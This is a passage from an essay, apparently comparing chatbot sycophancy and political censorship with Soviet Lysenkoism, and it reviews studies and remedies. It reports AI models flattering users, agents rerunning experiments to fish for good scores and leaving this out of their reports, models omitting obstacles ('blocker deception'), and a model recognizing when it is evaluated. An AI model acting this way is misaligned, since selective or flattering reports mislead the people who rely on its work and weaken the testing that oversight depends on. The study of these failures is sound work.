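| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The effect on willingness to make amends was much smaller for real conflicts, where people had more information than the chatbot. The study measured what people said they would do, not whether they apologized. But participants rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. If developers train on those ratings, the advice that misled people becomes more common.

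### Reports that leave out bad news

An AI agent that reports on its own work can mislead people without agreeing with any of their opinions. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for speed, and Fable 5's method did not help.

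Their reports looked much better than that. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well, which exploits the optimizer's curse. Fable 5's working notes described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports also described at length mechanisms that did very little, and barely acknowledged the existing work they had drawn on. Owen and Bye say that the reports weren't directly untrue. The reports were selective, like the letter from a Soviet breeding station that described only the plot that had survived the frost.

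OpenAI found a related problem in its newest models. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, reports that the two models did about as well as their predecessor on most alignment tests, but that in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception". A manager who reads a report that leaves out such an obstacle may build on unfinished work without having been told anything false.

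It isn't clear that approval training causes this. A reward for completed tasks could teach a model to make its work look complete even if no human rated the report. Owen and Bye leave open whether their models were cheating, confused or inconsistent. The effect on the reader is similar in each case, but the remedies may differ.

### Models under political rules

A sycophantic model adapts its answers to each user, while a model under state rules has to give everyone the approved answer. Since August 2023, China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that threatens state power or national unity. A 2024 technical standard tests this by requiring a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a second set that it ought to answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, so a developer can't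 pass by having the model avoid all political questions.

The United States has a much narrower rule. A July 2025 executive order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it lists diversity policies as an ideology to exclude. The order doesn't cover what companies sell to the public, though a company might prefer to train one model for both markets.

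Such rules affect political answers. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The center has an obvious interest in this result, but the difference is large and unsurprising given the rules.

For a planner, it matters more whether the distortion spreads to subjects that the rules don't mention. Evidence that it does comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which had DeepSeek's R1 model write computer programs. In November 2025 it reported serious security flaws in 19% of the programs when the request mentioned nothing political, and in 27% when the request said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike could not see how DeepSeek had trained the model, but suggested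 that political training had accidentally taught R1 to associate words like "Tibet" with bad behaviour.

Other evidence suggests that the distortion can stay fairly contained. Early in 2025 Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions on about 300 censored topics, and reported that its scores in mathematics and reasoning hardly changed. If censorship had damaged R1's general reasoning, removing it should have raised those scores. But ordinary mathematics problems don't mention censored topics such as Tibet, so these tests would have missed the effect that CrowdStrike found. With evidence from only one model and one main experiment, it seems possible that the distortion spreads to unrelated tasks, but this is far from established.

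A rule can do harm without affecting other subjects if it covers the one the planner needs. Genetics had little to do with politics until Lysenko and Prezent made it political. A model that had learned to give only an approved account of the famine of 1959–61 would be a poor advisor on grain quotas, however good it was at mathematics.

### How far the resemblance to Soviet science goes

Soviet scientists faced a few powerful people who wanted the same answer from everyone, whereas chatbots learn from raters and users who disagree with each other. A sycophantic chatbot could agree with both a farmer who believes in close planting and a neighbour who doubts it. This makes a single nationwide mistake less likely as long as farmers decide for themselves. If one minister decides for all of them, the chatbot will tend to confirm what the minister already thinks, and any mistake will affect the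 whole country. Political rules for chatbots come closer to Lysenkoism than training for approval does, because they fix the answer in advance.

The punishments are hardly comparable. The Soviet state imprisoned and shot biologists, while training only makes an unpopular answer less likely. Developers can also undo the training by restoring an earlier version of the model, as OpenAI did within days, whereas Soviet genetics took decades to recover from the purge.

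In both cases the advisor often has better information than it passes on. When Petr Zhukovskii recanted in 1948, he said he still believed in competition between plants. The assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested could name the right poet, and Fable 5's notes recorded what its reruns were for. A chatbot's user can easily get some of this information by starting a new conversation and asking without revealing an opinion. A Soviet breeder asked about vernalization in 1937 would already have known what Stalin thought. Starting a new conversation may not help if the chatbot remembers earlier ones, and OpenAI says that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse.

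A researcher can ask a model the same question a thousand times, changing only the opinion that the user expresses. This isolates the effect of the opinion almost perfectly, as Vavilov's plots isolated the effect of the soil. But the thousand answers aren't independent opinions, because they all come from one model. An official who consults ten copies of the same chatbot learns little more than from one, just as Moscow learned little more from ten breeding stations with frightened staff than from one.

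Outside testing of AI models has also survived, whereas in Soviet agronomy it mostly ended once Lysenko ran the academy. Universities publish unflattering results about commercial models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator. The models themselves may be a bigger threat to these tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being evaluated. If a model reports bad news only when it suspects a test, its good scores are weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary work. Visitors who inspected China's "satellite" fields had a similar problem, although people had arranged what they saw.

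### Remedies and their results

The easiest remedy is to ask for the truth. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers before the text that Claude 2's reward model scored. The answers it then chose were consistently less sycophantic than those chosen without the request, though there was still plenty of room for improvement. On the hardest misconceptions, they had a deliberately sycophantic model write 4,096 answers and used the ordinary reward model to choose the best, which was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect judge would have reduced this to about 25%, so in most of these cases the reward model scored a sycophantic answer above an available truthful one. Similarly, OpenAI says that instructions it added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce omissions in GPT-6.2's reports.

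Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the 55:45 example, a penalty of 0.2 would cancel the raters' bias and leave agreement at 50%. They prove that the right penalty blocks the increase in agreement while changing the rest of the training as little as possible, but they haven't trained a chatbot this way. An earlier experiment by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman found that a penalty on agreement reduced sycophancy. But the developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs, and training may teach the chatbot to agree in ways that the detector misses.

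Yang and colleagues found a pattern in a model's internal activity that distinguishes agreeing from disagreeing answers, then subtracted it while the model answered. On 20 test questions, average sycophancy on a scale of 0 to 100 fell from 27 to 16 in one model, with little loss of coherence. In the other two models it fell by 5 or 6 points, which could be chance. They didn't test the approach they prefer, which is for developers to start earlier by choosing both the text that a model learns to predict and the example answers more carefully. They prefer it because most of the sycophancy in their models was in place before approval training.

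Training models on answers that a computer can check, instead of on human approval, would deal with many factual errors, but it may not change how a model handles opinions. One of the three models, OLMo 3, had a final stage of training on checkable tasks. Its tendency to side with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points during that stage, far more than during approval training.

Developers can also overdo the correction. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a model trained not to give in may stop changing its mind when it should. Suppose users challenge 100 answers, 70 of which were right. A model that always gives in would abandon the 70 right answers, while one that never gives in would keep the 30 wrong ones, even when the user has just pointed out the error. A test that counts only how often a model backs down would give the one that never does a perfect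 score.
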